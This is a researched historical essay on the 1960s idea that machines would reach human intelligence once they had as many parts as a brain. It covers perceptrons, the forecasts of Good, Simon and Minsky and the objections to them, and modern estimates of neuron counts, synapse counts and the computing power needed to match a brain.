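# The 1960s forecast that machines would match the human brain once they had as many connections

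## Neurons, synapses and the computers of the 1960s

In the late 1950s and the 1960s, some researchers and writers expected machines to reach human intelligence once they had about as many working parts as a human brain, and to pass it soon afterwards. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". People still discuss the forecast because engineers have since reached several versions of the count. Simulations of that size have not produced understanding, but networks that learn from data have become more capable as they have grown. It is still unclear which part of the old argument was right.

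The parts in question were neurons, or the connections between them.

### How neurons signal and learn

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and fires when their combined effect is large enough. Branches called dendrites collect most of the incoming signals, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries the cell's own signal away. The axon ends at a synapse, the junction through which one neuron affects another. According to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, an electrical pulse arriving there releases chemicals that open channels in the next cell's dendrite, and the ions that pass through change that cell's electric charge. If the change reaches a threshold, the next cell sends its own pulse.

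A typical neuron takes input from several thousand others through connections called synapses. A single input usually shifts its voltage by less than a thousandth of a volt, so many have to arrive close together before the cell fires. Excitatory synapses push the cell towards firing, and inhibitory ones hold it back. Tuthill's *Summation of Synaptic Potentials* compares the cell to a polling station, where the yes votes have to exceed the no votes. The cell fires either a full pulse or none. By Good's figure, it then cannot fire again for about a millisecond, which limits it to about a thousand pulses a second.

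If every synapse kept the same strength for life, the same signals would always have the same effect and the brain could not learn. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested how experience might change a synapse's strength. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* reprints the passage in which Hebb supposed that when cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A more effective at firing B. A later slogan shortens this idea, known as Hebb's learning rule, to "cells that fire together wire together".

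The evidence for Hebb's idea is strong but not conclusive. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews four tests that other neuroscientists had proposed. Learning should leave detectable changes in synaptic strength, blocking those changes should prevent learning, and undoing them later should erase the memory. In the fourth and hardest test, making the same changes in an untrained animal should give it a memory of something it never experienced. Most of the support comes from blocking experiments, and there is very little for the last test. In one striking erasure experiment, researchers paired footshocks with light pulses that stimulated the pathway carrying sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Weakening that pathway afterwards removed the learned fear, and strengthening it again brought the fear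 back.

The majority view is that memory is stored mainly in the synapses, but some results fit it less well. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) accepts that synaptic change helps to cause learned behaviour, but calls it unproven that synapses are the primary and only store. Researchers have revived fear memories in rodents after the strengthened synapses had lost their extra strength, and some flatworms keep a memory after regrowing an entire head. Molecules inside the cell may hold part of the record, so a count of synapses might leave out some of what a brain stores.

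### An artificial neuron in numbers

An artificial neuron is a simple unit, in hardware or software, that sums weighted inputs and applies a threshold to produce an output. It leaves out nearly everything else a biological neuron does. Each weight is a number that represents a synapse's strength, positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one.

Take a unit with three inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Let the weights be 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4, and the threshold 0.5. With the first two inputs on and the third off, the sum is

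(1 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.5) + (0 × −0.4) = 1.1

This is above the threshold, so the output is 1. With the first and third inputs on and the second off, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the output is 0.

Suppose the second answer is wrong and the unit should have fired. A trainer can add 0.2 to the weight of each input that was on. The weights are now 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the same inputs add up to 0.6, and the unit fires. It still gives 1 for the first pattern. The unit has learned through changes to two weights, with no change to its wiring.

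Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that a correction procedure of this kind finishes after a finite number of steps. This holds only if some set of weights gives the right answers, and sometimes none does. For example, no single unit can fire when exactly one of two inputs is on but not when both are on or both are off. Its threshold must be above zero so that it doesn't fire when both are off. Each input's weight must reach that threshold so that the unit fires when only that input is on. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the unit also fires when both are on.

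Good called the sum-and-threshold picture a slight oversimplification of real neurons, but it may be a larger one. The dendrites of some cells amplify or weaken signals on their way in, and a few kinds even generate pulses themselves, as Tuthill notes. One biological neuron may therefore do the work of several artificial ones, which is a problem for comparisons that match them one for one.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

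Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, developed the best-known learning machine of the period. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) rejected the view that the brain stores coded images and compares new sights with them. He held that memory consists of new pathways, so that a familiar stimulus triggers the right response directly. He named Hebb as an inspiration but complained that Hebb had never produced a model for predicting behaviour.

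The perceptron made the news before its hardware was built. On 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. At the first demonstration, the perceptron was a program on a five-ton IBM 704 mainframe that simulated the planned hardware, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. An archive catalogue entry, SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*, dates the press demonstration of the purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron, to 23 June 1960. In a lecture between the two events, Good dryly put the choice of a good name, the publicity it had won and a grant of $100,000 first among Rosenblatt's contributions.

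The Mark I filled several cabinets but had very few parts compared with a brain. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) lists 400 light sensors, set in a 20-by-20 grid where a camera's film would go, 512 association units and eight response units. Operators wired the sensors to the association units by hand, following a random pattern printed by an IBM 704. With all 512 units in use, each could have at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory wires. When a unit's inputs passed the threshold, it sent a response unit a voltage between −11 and +11, which was its weight. Each unit's voltage was set by a dial, a potentiometer turned by a small electric motor, and the 512 dials were the machine's entire memory. Even at full power, a dial turned only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator had to wait about ten minutes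 for the motors to fall silent, then do the same at a second setting.

Training worked as in the three-input example. The operator showed the machine a pattern and threw a switch beside each response unit that was wrong. Current then flowed back to the motors of the association units that had been active in the mistake, turning their dials until the answer changed.

The results were mixed. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported an early test of a Mark I trained to respond to the letter X. It detected all ten X's it was shown, but also responded to 59% of the other letters, including every E and every O. The machine did better with simpler shapes. With some practice in what to ignore and four looks at each picture, half the machine found every X and raised no false alarms, although each shape was shown only six times. When a second shape was also in view,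 that half found only 60% of the X's.

Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, the most famous brain-like machine of the day, expected more parts to fix only some of its failings. He had already worked out on paper that, with enough association units, its chance of a correct answer could come as close to certainty as anyone liked if the patterns fell into classes whose members resembled one another. He did not think this would work for relations. A perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it, and he concluded that such tasks seemed to need a system "more advanced in principle".

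A working definition of understanding is using information correctly in new situations and relating it to other knowledge. For an automaton, Good had a looser criterion, which any adequate way of symbolising or classifying a class of stimuli would meet. In people, he thought, the difference between understanding and merely behaving correctly was mainly the ability to put it into words. He remembered a very good swimmer at his school who was highly intelligent but could not explain his own breast-stroke. A perceptron that sorted squares from circles might meet Good's criterion. It meets the working definition only partly at best, since it recognised shapes in positions it had not met in training but could not handle relations between objects.

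### Two routes to machine intelligence

Good described two routes to an intelligent machine. One, which included the perceptron, was to imitate the physiology of the brain, at least to some extent. The other was to analyse activities that people call intelligent, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and program a general-purpose computer to perform them without simulating neurons.

Most of the work in 1959 took the programming route, which Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, called the more productive approach so far. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that looked ahead through possible moves, stored how past positions had turned out and adjusted how it evaluated new ones. By 1964 it consistently beat him. The Logic Theory Program of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had found proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*,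 Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and at least one was shorter than the original.

A programmer has to spell out the steps of a task, and nobody knows the steps for much of what people do. Burck quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who observed that people who pick a pattern out of a jumble often cannot say how they did it. Copying the brain seemed to avoid this problem, because, as Good pointed out, it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. The number of parts therefore became important, since a builder who does not know how a brain works can still count its parts. Samuel objected that not enough was known about how the brain's cells connect to make a reasonable copy. Good wanted researchers to pursue both programming and copying the brain.

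### A large computer of about 1965

Whichever route they chose, researchers had little computing power. In 1955 the Memory Test Computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory averaged 75,000 instructions a second when it worked from its fast memory, and it had a little over 28,000 16-bit registers, according to the *Memory Test Computer Programming Reference Manual* (Bagley, 1955). Ten years later the fastest computer in the world was Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600, introduced in 1964. It carried out about three million instructions a second at its peak, and its main memory held at most 131,072 60-bit words, a little under one megabyte.

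Burck wrote that the brain has about 10 billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each, or a trillion connections in all. He also repeated an estimate that duplicating them all, at five cents a neuron and one cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. His own figures give about $10.5 billion, so either the estimate assumed far larger counts or someone made an error of a factor of about a hundred million.

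The CDC 6600 compares poorly with the brain even without the quintillion figure. Storing one number for each of Burck's connections, at one word each, would have filled the memories of more than seven million CDC 6600s. A single machine executing one instruction per connection would have needed nearly four days to go through them all once, whereas a neuron can fire again after about a millisecond. Later estimates of the number of connections are much higher than Burck's.

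## What was predicted in the 1960s, and by whom

The fastest computers were so far behind the brain that anyone who put a date on machine intelligence was guessing. Good guessed more often than most, and his forecasts come closest to the idea that intelligence depends on the number of parts. Other researchers made equally bold forecasts but hardly mentioned the number of parts.

### Good's dates

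Good gave his first estimate in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. He thought a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This estimate applied only if somebody succeeded within the next hundred years, which Good called "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

Good gave the number of neurons in the human cortex as an argument against his own estimated date. In favour of the date, he thought that within ten years electronic parts would be small, cheap, more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast. He also pointed out that engineers can choose designs intelligently, while evolution works blindly.

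After giving the estimate, Good used the idea of a critical size to predict how suddenly the change would arrive. If a mechanical brain is of little use until it is nearly big enough, people will go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He also expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. This was one reason he wanted research on ordinary programs to continue, since it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that the efficient machine of the future would combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose wiring was partly random. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed.

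In his short 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good gave the year as 1978, "for what it is worth". He thought that programming alone might fall short. Builders might need to give machines a structure like the brain's and train them as parents train a baby, first with demonstrations and reinforcement, both positive and negative, and later by talking to them. The hard part would be to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a little more spending would get from there to "the baby Newton and better". Here, too, Good expected a high cost because the brain has ten billion neurons, but he did not derive the year from that number. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. If there were one, machines would be superb at finding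 information and would write music and poetry quickly, but without much inspiration.

Good's longest treatment of the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines.

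Good thought the first such machine was likely to contain a very large artificial neural net, and this time he argued from numbers. He took the human cortex to have about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and a great many of them working at once. Computers would probably gain a speed advantage of about a million to one over the brain, but he doubted that this would make up for doing one thing at a time. He therefore expected the machine to be "ultraparallel". To connect so many parts, he suggested putting a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in each artificial neuron. Neighbouring neurons could then connect by tuning to the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger.

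Good did not say that a machine would need as many parts of any particular kind as a human brain has. He guessed that to compete with the brain at recalling things, a machine would need "millions of units capable of parallel operation", far fewer than five billion. He also suspected that the brain carries out more operations than a machine would need, because it has to allow for unreliable neurons. He even thought it just possible that a machine without ultraparallel working would get there first.

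Good also had requirements other than size. He wrote that the network could learn the meanings of words for itself, "provided that the parameters are correctly chosen" and that it was properly connected to its "sensorium and motorium", its inputs and outputs. He seems to have used "parameters" to mean settings that a designer picks, since he expected people to find the right ones by speculation, theory and experiment. Today the word usually means numbers that training adjusts, such as connection weights. If all these requirements were met, the machine could learn from experience through reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He thought the teaching would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, because what a robot does is concrete.

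Good even proposed a learning rule. Each artificial synapse would have a fixed set of possible strengths. Whenever it helped to fire or silence an artificial neuron, it would have a small chance of moving up one step, and if it went unused for long enough, it would have a small chance of moving down one. With larger chances, the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful. The rule was based on a wider theory, Good's revision of Hebb's theory.

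Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to many of the original texts for a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reports that Good changed his date again in 1970. Good now expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was about 24 years away, whereas his first estimate, twelve years earlier, had put the artificial brain about 20 years away. The first estimate, however, was for a "really useful" brain, which was a less ambitious goal.

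### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who co-wrote the Logic Theory Program, said in a 1957 talk quoted by Muehlhauser that machines that think, learn and create already existed. In a "visible future", they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made some narrower predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. In October 1964, three years before the deadline, Burck reported that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice, but that Simon stood by the forecast.

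In another often-quoted sentence, from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The prediction is less sweeping in context. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to describe the jobs in which people would keep their greatest advantage over machines, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon was discussing which work would be worth automating, and may not have had a machine with general human intelligence in mind.

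In 1961 Marvin Minsky of MIT, then 33, wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Three years later, Burck reported in *Fortune* that Minsky's estimate was thirty years, provided that very smart people first worked very long hours. Minsky thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work. "If we loaf," he said, "we may never have it." By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

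Simon and Minsky based these forecasts on programs. Minsky divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and a programmer could work on all five without knowing how many neurons a brain has. The General Problem Solver, by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, broke a problem into smaller ones and worked through those first. Burck described how Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT had used it to model an investment officer who chose shares for a trust. In several tests the resulting program predicted the officer's choices very accurately, down to the number of shares in each company. Results like this made it reasonable to think that programs could reproduce more of human thought.

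A remark Minsky made at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser reprints, shows most clearly how little the number of parts mattered to him. Rosenblatt had first simulated the perceptron on the IBM 704, a mainframe that did one small operation after another. Minsky doubted that a 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible with a larger memory. He could not have thought so if he had expected intelligence to require ten billion parts.

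Newell and Simon also described a threshold, but theirs concerned the program. They imagined a very large program that many people had written independently over a long period, running on a computer with access to a rich environment and able to modify itself in the light of experience. As its behaviour became more complex, they thought, it might eventually surprise even the people who had written it, and they were prepared to call that creativity. In this passage, which Burck quotes, they described a machine that reaches the threshold by accumulating instructions and experience, and did not mention how many circuits it would need.

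### The objections of the day

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program regularly beat him, thought the limits of the computer lay "not in the machine but in man". He told Burck that anyone who teaches a machine to be intelligent seems to need a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the machine will end up with. On this view, the teacher must have that understanding first, and more hardware cannot replace it. Samuel still expected that in about twenty years businessmen would be discussing problems with computers almost as they did with employees.

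He admitted one apparent exception to his rule. Someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of its makers. But so little was known about the brain's connections that he likened the chance of this to the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better.

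Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had made the point about connections a year earlier, in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that the brain had some ten billion neurons, while the largest simulated nets had a few thousand. He also wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Shannon thought this line of research was important but did not expect much from it for a decade or two unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough.

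Time's *The Cybernated Generation* (1965) raised the same objection, reporting that researchers had traced few of the major connections among the brain's neurons and might never trace them. It said most scientists now thought people had overstated the likeness between a neuron and a vacuum tube or transistor, since each neuron was itself like a computer. An expert at the computer maker Honeywell conceded a "crude similarity" between computers and brains but put the computer at about the level of an amoeba.

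Two years later, Life magazine went into more detail in a passage reprinted by Graham-Cumming (2026) in *The eerie interface of man and machine*. Its writers supposed that engineers might link many computers to imitate the layers of the brain. The equipment for even a twentieth of the brain's capacity would fill several barns, they wrote, and no one would know how to hook it up, because nobody had anything like a wiring diagram. Even with a diagram, someone would still have to write the program. A veteran programmer told them that it takes 15 to 20 years to "program" a child, who can at least learn. People would have to feed a machine millions of separate little things every day, and after three years it might still add two and two and get five.

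The lack of a wiring diagram is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain connection by connection. It matters less for Good's proposal, in which the designer chooses some general settings and training determines the rest. That proposal depends on the training working, and the programmer in Life had doubts about whether it would. In 1967 nobody could cite a large network that had learned anything difficult.

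Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, doubted that faster hardware would be enough. In his September 1964 talk *Time Is*, Campaigne (1964) took the usual figure of 10^120 positions for chess. Even if only one in a million mattered and a computer could process a million a second, he calculated, it would need about 3 × 10^100 years to get through them. "So speed by itself will not do much", he concluded, and the answer would have to come from software. He also considered machines with many parts working in parallel, perhaps a little like the brain, but how to program them was "almost unexplored". Campaigne favoured building a thinking machine, which he called a matter of self-respect. But he thought it fatuous to predict that a machine would soon be chess champion, since bicycles aren't allowed in Olympic footraces either.

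At the 1961 panel, Minsky described his hopes for the IBM 704 and said he was also willing to bet that it could one day read print faster than a human. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### The quotation in Life

Popular journalism was sometimes less careful. The Rough Type blog post *The machines are taking over* quotes a Life feature from the spring of 1961, published under a headline warning that computers "soon may outthink" man. Its writer, Warren R. Young, reported that the perceptron could learn things by itself and was so complex that even its inventor could not predict how it would react to a new problem. In the test that Murray reported the same year, the perceptron mistook more than half of the letters other than X for an X.

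The most famous forecast of the period appeared in the same magazine in November 1970, but it may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it began to educate itself it would be at genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable optimistic and said they would need 15 years.

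The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. He denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser collects further reasons for doubt. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that nobody had demonstrated the robot to Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky's later account of his own views is not much more reliable. In the 1990s he remembered having agreed with the computer scientist John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

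It also contains no number of parts. Elsewhere in the article, Darrach did compare machines with the brain by size. He reported plans for a computer that would store more than a trillion bits, one estimate of the brain's capacity, and called big memories essential to complex intelligence. But in the next paragraph he wrote that the hardware's size and efficiency mattered less than the sophistication of the programming.

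### Machines that wake up in fiction

The best example of a machine that crosses a threshold simply by growing comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Engineers on the Moon keep adding hardware to the computer that runs much of the colony, including memories and "associational neural nets". The narrator, who repairs it, gives the human brain about ten billion neurons. By its third year the computer has more than one and a half times as many neuristors, electronic parts that do the work of neurons, and it becomes self-aware. The narrator says that, according to psychologists, self-awareness appears automatically in any brain with a "very high number of associational paths", and he doesn't see why it should matter whether the paths are protein or platinum.

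Those paths are close to what neuroscientists call synapses, though Heinlein gave no figure for them. His threshold also concerned self-awareness. Before the computer woke up, it could already steer freighters by calculating their trajectories and answer questions on incomplete information. Afterwards it kept learning, mostly by reading everything it could get. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", also from the mid-1960s, the world's telephone network comes alive after satellites link its exchanges.

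Clarke made a different prediction when he wrote about real machines. In his Playboy essay *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), he expected that once machines became intelligent, they would improve one another in a kind of chain reaction, and he drew on Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. He also quoted Minsky on a "threshold" after which the world would not be the same. Minsky meant a level of ability that machines would reach as they improved, and he did not say how many parts they would need to reach it.

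### How widespread the optimism was

Great confidence was common among the few founders of artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser put the peak of the excitement between 1956 and 1973. He cites a later recollection that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Some founders thought that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and others expected to find out how people think within a few years. But the vast majority of early publications in the field contain no forecast, so a handful of quotable people may have given a misleading picture of everyone else.

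The first known survey supports this. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. Some of the early confidence had gone by then, so the same people might have predicted earlier dates in 1962.

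None of these forecasts makes the date depend on a machine having as many synapses as a brain. Good came closest with his critical size, but he gave no figure for it and required much more than size. Forecasts that derive a date from the brain's capacity appear later. A collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three forecasts of human-level machines from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extend the growth of computing power until it equals the brain's. The strict version, in which a machine becomes intelligent once it has as many connections as the brain, therefore looks like a later simplification of what people wrote in the 1960s.

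### The argument in four premises

Much of the strict version of the forecast dates from the 1960s, and each of its steps can be tested separately.

1. **Machine parts can stand in for the brain's.** An artificial neuron or connection does whatever it is in a real one that matters for intelligence, so it makes sense to count one against the other. Good largely accepted this. Time's writers doubted it when they compared a single neuron to a whole computer.

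2. **Intelligence appears at a critical size.** A machine well below that size is of little use, and one near it is suddenly very useful. Good thought this probable. Minsky evidently did not, if a 704 with more memory might do.

3. **Reaching that size is enough.** Once a machine has the parts, it needs nothing else that is hard to supply. Heinlein's computer wakes up on roughly these terms. Good rejected the idea, since he also asked for the right settings, inputs and outputs, and a long education, and for Samuel and Shannon the missing knowledge was the main obstacle.

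4. **Hardware growth will therefore set the date.** If the other premises hold, a forecaster needs only the number of parts in a brain and the rate at which machines are growing.

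## How many parts a brain has, and which of them to count

To match a machine to the brain part for part, someone has to count the brain's parts and decide which kind matters. Writers in the 1960s had poor figures for both neurons and synapses. The counts are much better now, but there is still no settled answer about which parts to count, and estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by a factor of about a hundred million.

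### Neurons

Good's figure of five billion neurons covered only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He and Burck both used ten billion for the whole brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces other scientists' estimates from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. By about 1991 the accepted figure had become 100 billion, but Goriely could find no study that supported it.

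A better count came in 2009 from a method that starts by dissolving the brain. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the steps. Detergent breaks up the tissue and leaves the cell nuclei suspended in liquid. Researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain them with a fluorescent dye and count those in a small sample under a microscope. A second marker, for a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei, shows what share of the cells were neurons. For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, researchers took four samples from each suspension and counted 60 to 300 nuclei in each sample.

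In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues used this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons. An older technique, stereology, keeps the tissue intact and samples it systematically under the microscope. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, which used stereology on four Danish brains, describes the 2009 result, excluding the cerebellum, as within the normal range.

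Goriely shows that four brains can't give a very precise average. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the standard error was 8.1 billion divided by the square root of four, or 4.05 billion. For a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.18 standard errors, or 13 billion, on either side of the average. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group, Lent's, used the method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. According to Goriely, differences in the subjects' sex, age or brain weight don't convincingly explain the gap. Lent's *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) still defends the higher figure against criticism of the small samples.

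The dispute makes little difference to the forecast, because any of these averages is at least six times what Good and Burck assumed. The location of the neurons matters more. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives about 69 billion for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That is some 80% of the total in about a tenth of the brain's mass. The cortex has only about 16 billion, roughly three times Good's figure.

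A very few people have no cerebellum. In some reported cases, this barely affected the person's intelligence, though other researchers dispute these reports and some patients have severe difficulties. If the reports are right, a machine could have only a fifth as many neurons as the brain and still do much of what Good meant by thinking.

The brain also has about as many other cells as neurons. They mostly keep the neurons working, but some also seem to help process information. Carlsmith doubted that they would add much to the total, partly because, by one estimate, each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

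### Synapses

Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found were between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) for the whole brain.

The figures from the 1960s fall on both sides of that range. Burck's average of 100 connections per neuron gave a trillion in all, at least a hundred times too few. Good wrote of "thousands of synapses" on each of five billion cortical neurons. If that means between 1,000 and 10,000, the cortex would have 5 to 50 trillion. In the same paragraph he passed on a figure of 300,000 per neuron, which a speaker named P. Mueller had offered at an engineers' meeting. That would make 1,500 trillion, 30 to 300 times as many.

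### Two price tags

Good also wrote that with a hundred billion dollars it might be possible to simulate all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each, which implies ten billion neurons. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another writer had valued at £100 billion or more. But he thought its builders were unlikely to raise more than a thousandth of Keynes's value. That was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, enough for 28 million artificial neurons.

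Good added no separate cost for connections. In the figures Burck printed, connections at a cent each account for $10 billion of the $10.5 billion total. Burck also wrote that some neurons have as many as 10,000 connections. If all of them did, there would be 100 trillion connections, costing about $1 trillion. The published figure of more than $1 quintillion is still a million times higher. A total of about that size would result if each of the ten billion neurons were connected to every other, making 10^20 connections. Whoever made the estimate may have assumed this, though no brain is wired that way.

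By today's counts, a machine with as many parts as a brain would cost about $860 billion at Good's price per neuron, or between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at a cent per synapse.

### Stored bits

A synapse's strength can change with learning, so counting synapses leaves out how much each one stores. The usual measure of storage is the bit, which is enough to tell two possibilities apart. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing reported estimates of the brain's capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and leaned towards the low end.

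John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, estimated how fast the brain's nerve cells receive information. In a 1958 passage that Carlsmith quotes, he supposed that each cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one bit. For 10^10 cells, that comes to 1.4 × 10^11 bits a second. Keeping all of it for sixty years would require storing nearly 3 × 10^20 bits, more than 200,000 times Turing's highest figure.

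Later researchers tried to estimate how many strengths a synapse can have. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other work that Carlsmith cites suggests one bit per synapse, or even a quarter of a bit. At 4.7 bits, the brain's synapses would hold between about 60 and 590 terabytes, and at a quarter of a bit, between about 3 and 30. If molecules inside the cell also store part of a memory, as some neuroscientists suspect, even the higher range could be too low.

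### Moravec's retina calculation

A brain also has to quickly use what it stores. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed by taking a part of it whose job a computer could already do, working out how much computing that job took, and scaling that figure up to the whole brain. This method didn't require him to match neurons to machine parts.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

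1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 million instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied again:

1,000 million × 100,000 = 100 million million (10^14) instructions a second

He went on to use this number to forecast when computers would catch up with people.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain allows each of its 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that would each do the work of about a thousand neurons. His estimate therefore depends on a program being able to do the same job as those neurons, not on an artificial neuron being as good as a real one.

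Moravec's method depends on knowing what the retina does, and the retina does more than his calculation allows for. Carlsmith lists several other functions, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. Neuroscientists have since trained artificial networks to predict the pulses that retinal cells send in response to natural images. Carlsmith roughly estimates that running one of these networks for a whole retina would take about 10^13 operations a second, and running another would take about 10^14. Both figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. But these networks have to reproduce the signals of individual cells, which is harder than detecting edges and movements.

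The factor of 100,000 is doubtful too. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but another estimate is 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec defended using size by arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Multiplying his figure for the retina by these different factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

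### Counting operations at the synapse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his estimate on synapses. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal, for a total of about 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because the brain seems to have a great deal of redundancy.

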